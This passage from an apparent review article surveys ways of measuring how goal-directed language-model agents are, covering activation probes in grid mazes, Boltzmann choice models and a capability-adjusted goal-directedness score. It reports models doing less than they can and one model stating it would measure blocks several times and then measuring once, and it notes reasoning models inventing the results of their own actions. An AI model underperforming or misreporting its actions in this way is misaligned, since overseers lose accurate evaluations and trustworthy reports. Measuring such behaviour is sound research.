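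I would not put much weight on the 58%, though, because two moves are often optimal at once, so some mistakes will fit a reconstructed grid by chance. In the mazes, where such matches should be rarest, the figure was 37%. The real grids also predicted the agent's moves better overall, with about 87% of moves optimal on the real grids and 82.5% on the reconstructed ones. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to their method of reducing a blurred position to a single square.

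The probes also showed that the activations change as the model reasons. The accuracy of the reconstructed grid fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, this second probe predicted the next five moves in the right order 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing, so the activations contained some trace of a longer plan.

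A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, at particular places in the text. Replacing them in a single layer, at the tokens the probes had read, had no effect. The reconstructed grid is therefore a reasonable guess at what the agent believes, but nobody has shown that it guides the agent's moves.

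In all of these tests, the agent could see the whole grid. When Arghal and colleagues hid the squares the agent hadn't yet come close to, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and returned to known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left this version of the task out of their main evaluation because they couldn't tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

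### Boltzmann models fitted to language models

Okcu and colleagues came closest to calculating MEG for a language model agent. They ran GPT-OSS-20B 200 times in a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door, an environment with only 142 possible states. They assumed that the agent chooses each move by the Boltzmann formula, based on the value of the resulting state, and estimated these state values from 3,194 recorded decisions.

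On decisions held out from the fitting, the model's top prediction was correct 29.2% of the time when the agent had to move without reasoning, and 45.2% of the time when it could reason first. A uniform guess among four moves would be correct 25% of the time. Boltzmann choice with fitted values therefore predicts the agent's moves somewhat better than chance without reasoning, and much better with it.

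These percentages aren't MEG scores, because they count only the top prediction and the fitted model looks only one move ahead. Okcu and colleagues let a state's value depend on the language model's own activations in that state, rather than on a few outcomes such as reaching the goal. Their result is better evidence of how well the activations predict moves than of which goal the agent has. They also fixed β at 1, which is harmless here because rescaling the fitted values has the same effect as changing β. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also fixes β at 1 in one of its models of how language models choose.

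Okcu and colleagues then used the fitted values to test whether the agent acts on what it knows. A probe gives probabilities for the state the agent takes itself to be in. The *belief-action gap* is the value of the best move, averaged over those states, minus the value of the move the agent made. If the best move is worth 1.0 on average and the agent makes one worth 0.7, the gap is 0.3. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the probe's estimate of the state became less certain. The comparison is imperfect because they fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

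Another way to get a short list of actions is to offer the language model multiple-choice answers. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) described scenes in which someone has to comment on something like an acquaintance's bad cake. The language model chose among eight remarks, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues fitted a Boltzmann model whose utility function is a weighted sum of three aims: to convey the truth, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as a particular kind of speaker.

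The fitted weights moved in the expected direction when the models were prompted to be informative or kind. On held-out answers, the fitted model had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameter values. To get a goal-directedness score, one could compare the fitted model's predictions with a uniform guess over the eight remarks. The score would cover only situations in which the experimenter wrote the possible answers in advance.

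### Separating capability from goal-directedness

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse wanting to achieve something with being able to. The formula for their own measure, which takes account of what the agent is capable of, is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the agent's average reward, R₀ is the average reward from random actions, and R_c is the highest average reward that an agent with the same capabilities could get.

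Imagine three agents that repeatedly have to find the tallest of four blocks as part of a larger building task. A separate test shows how often each agent finds it when that is the only task:

| Agent | Success alone | Success in the larger task | MEG (nats) | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but committed | 35% | 35% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Strong but careless | 95% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Strong and committed | 95% | 95% | 1.13 | 1 |

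The weak agent does everything it can, but its choices are hard to tell from random ones, so MEG finds almost no evidence of a goal. The careless agent gets 0.45 nats, although it uses only part of its ability. GD reverses the order of these two agents. For someone asking whether a system would pursue its task harder if it became more capable, GD is the more relevant number. Someone who wants to know whether the goal helps to predict what the system does now should use MEG. (As with the mouse that has a poor nose, the weak agent's MEG score could be much higher if the observer knew what it perceived.)

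To use the formula, an evaluator has to estimate R_c, which nobody can observe directly. Everitt and colleagues do this by splitting a task into parts. In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with random errors of about 10%. The method has four steps:

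1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. Take the blocks from a run of the full task and add one of the recorded errors to each true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note their true combined height.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in 10,000 simulations and take the average as R_c.

Suppose there are five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and the simulation gives 17.4 centimetres. A model whose towers average 16.8 centimetres then has a GD of (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

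In a second task, the model had the height of each block and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build those towers while random disturbances changed some of its actions and irrelevant text interrupted it. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a GD of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short in the tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once.

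The results differed from plain success rates. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a configuration when they didn't have to plan it, but did no better than the other models when they did, so they got lower scores. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across the four tasks. It was also similar in a separate test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level of its estimated capability.

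All eight models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Everitt and colleagues also left out the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the results of their own actions. The numbers therefore don't show how goal-directed current agents are, though the method still applies.

By contrast, Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how much value an agent loses compared with the best possible action, whether or not the agent is capable of working out that action. They tested this measure on small reinforcement learning agents, not on language models.

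GD depends on the assumption that the model tries its hardest in the separate tests. Everitt and colleagues consider this plausible because the tests are short and simple. But if the careless agent in the table also made only a half-hearted attempt when its whole task was to find the tallest block, and succeeded 70% of the time there too, its GD would be 1. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring early to be brief, and this would count as a lack of goal-directedness.
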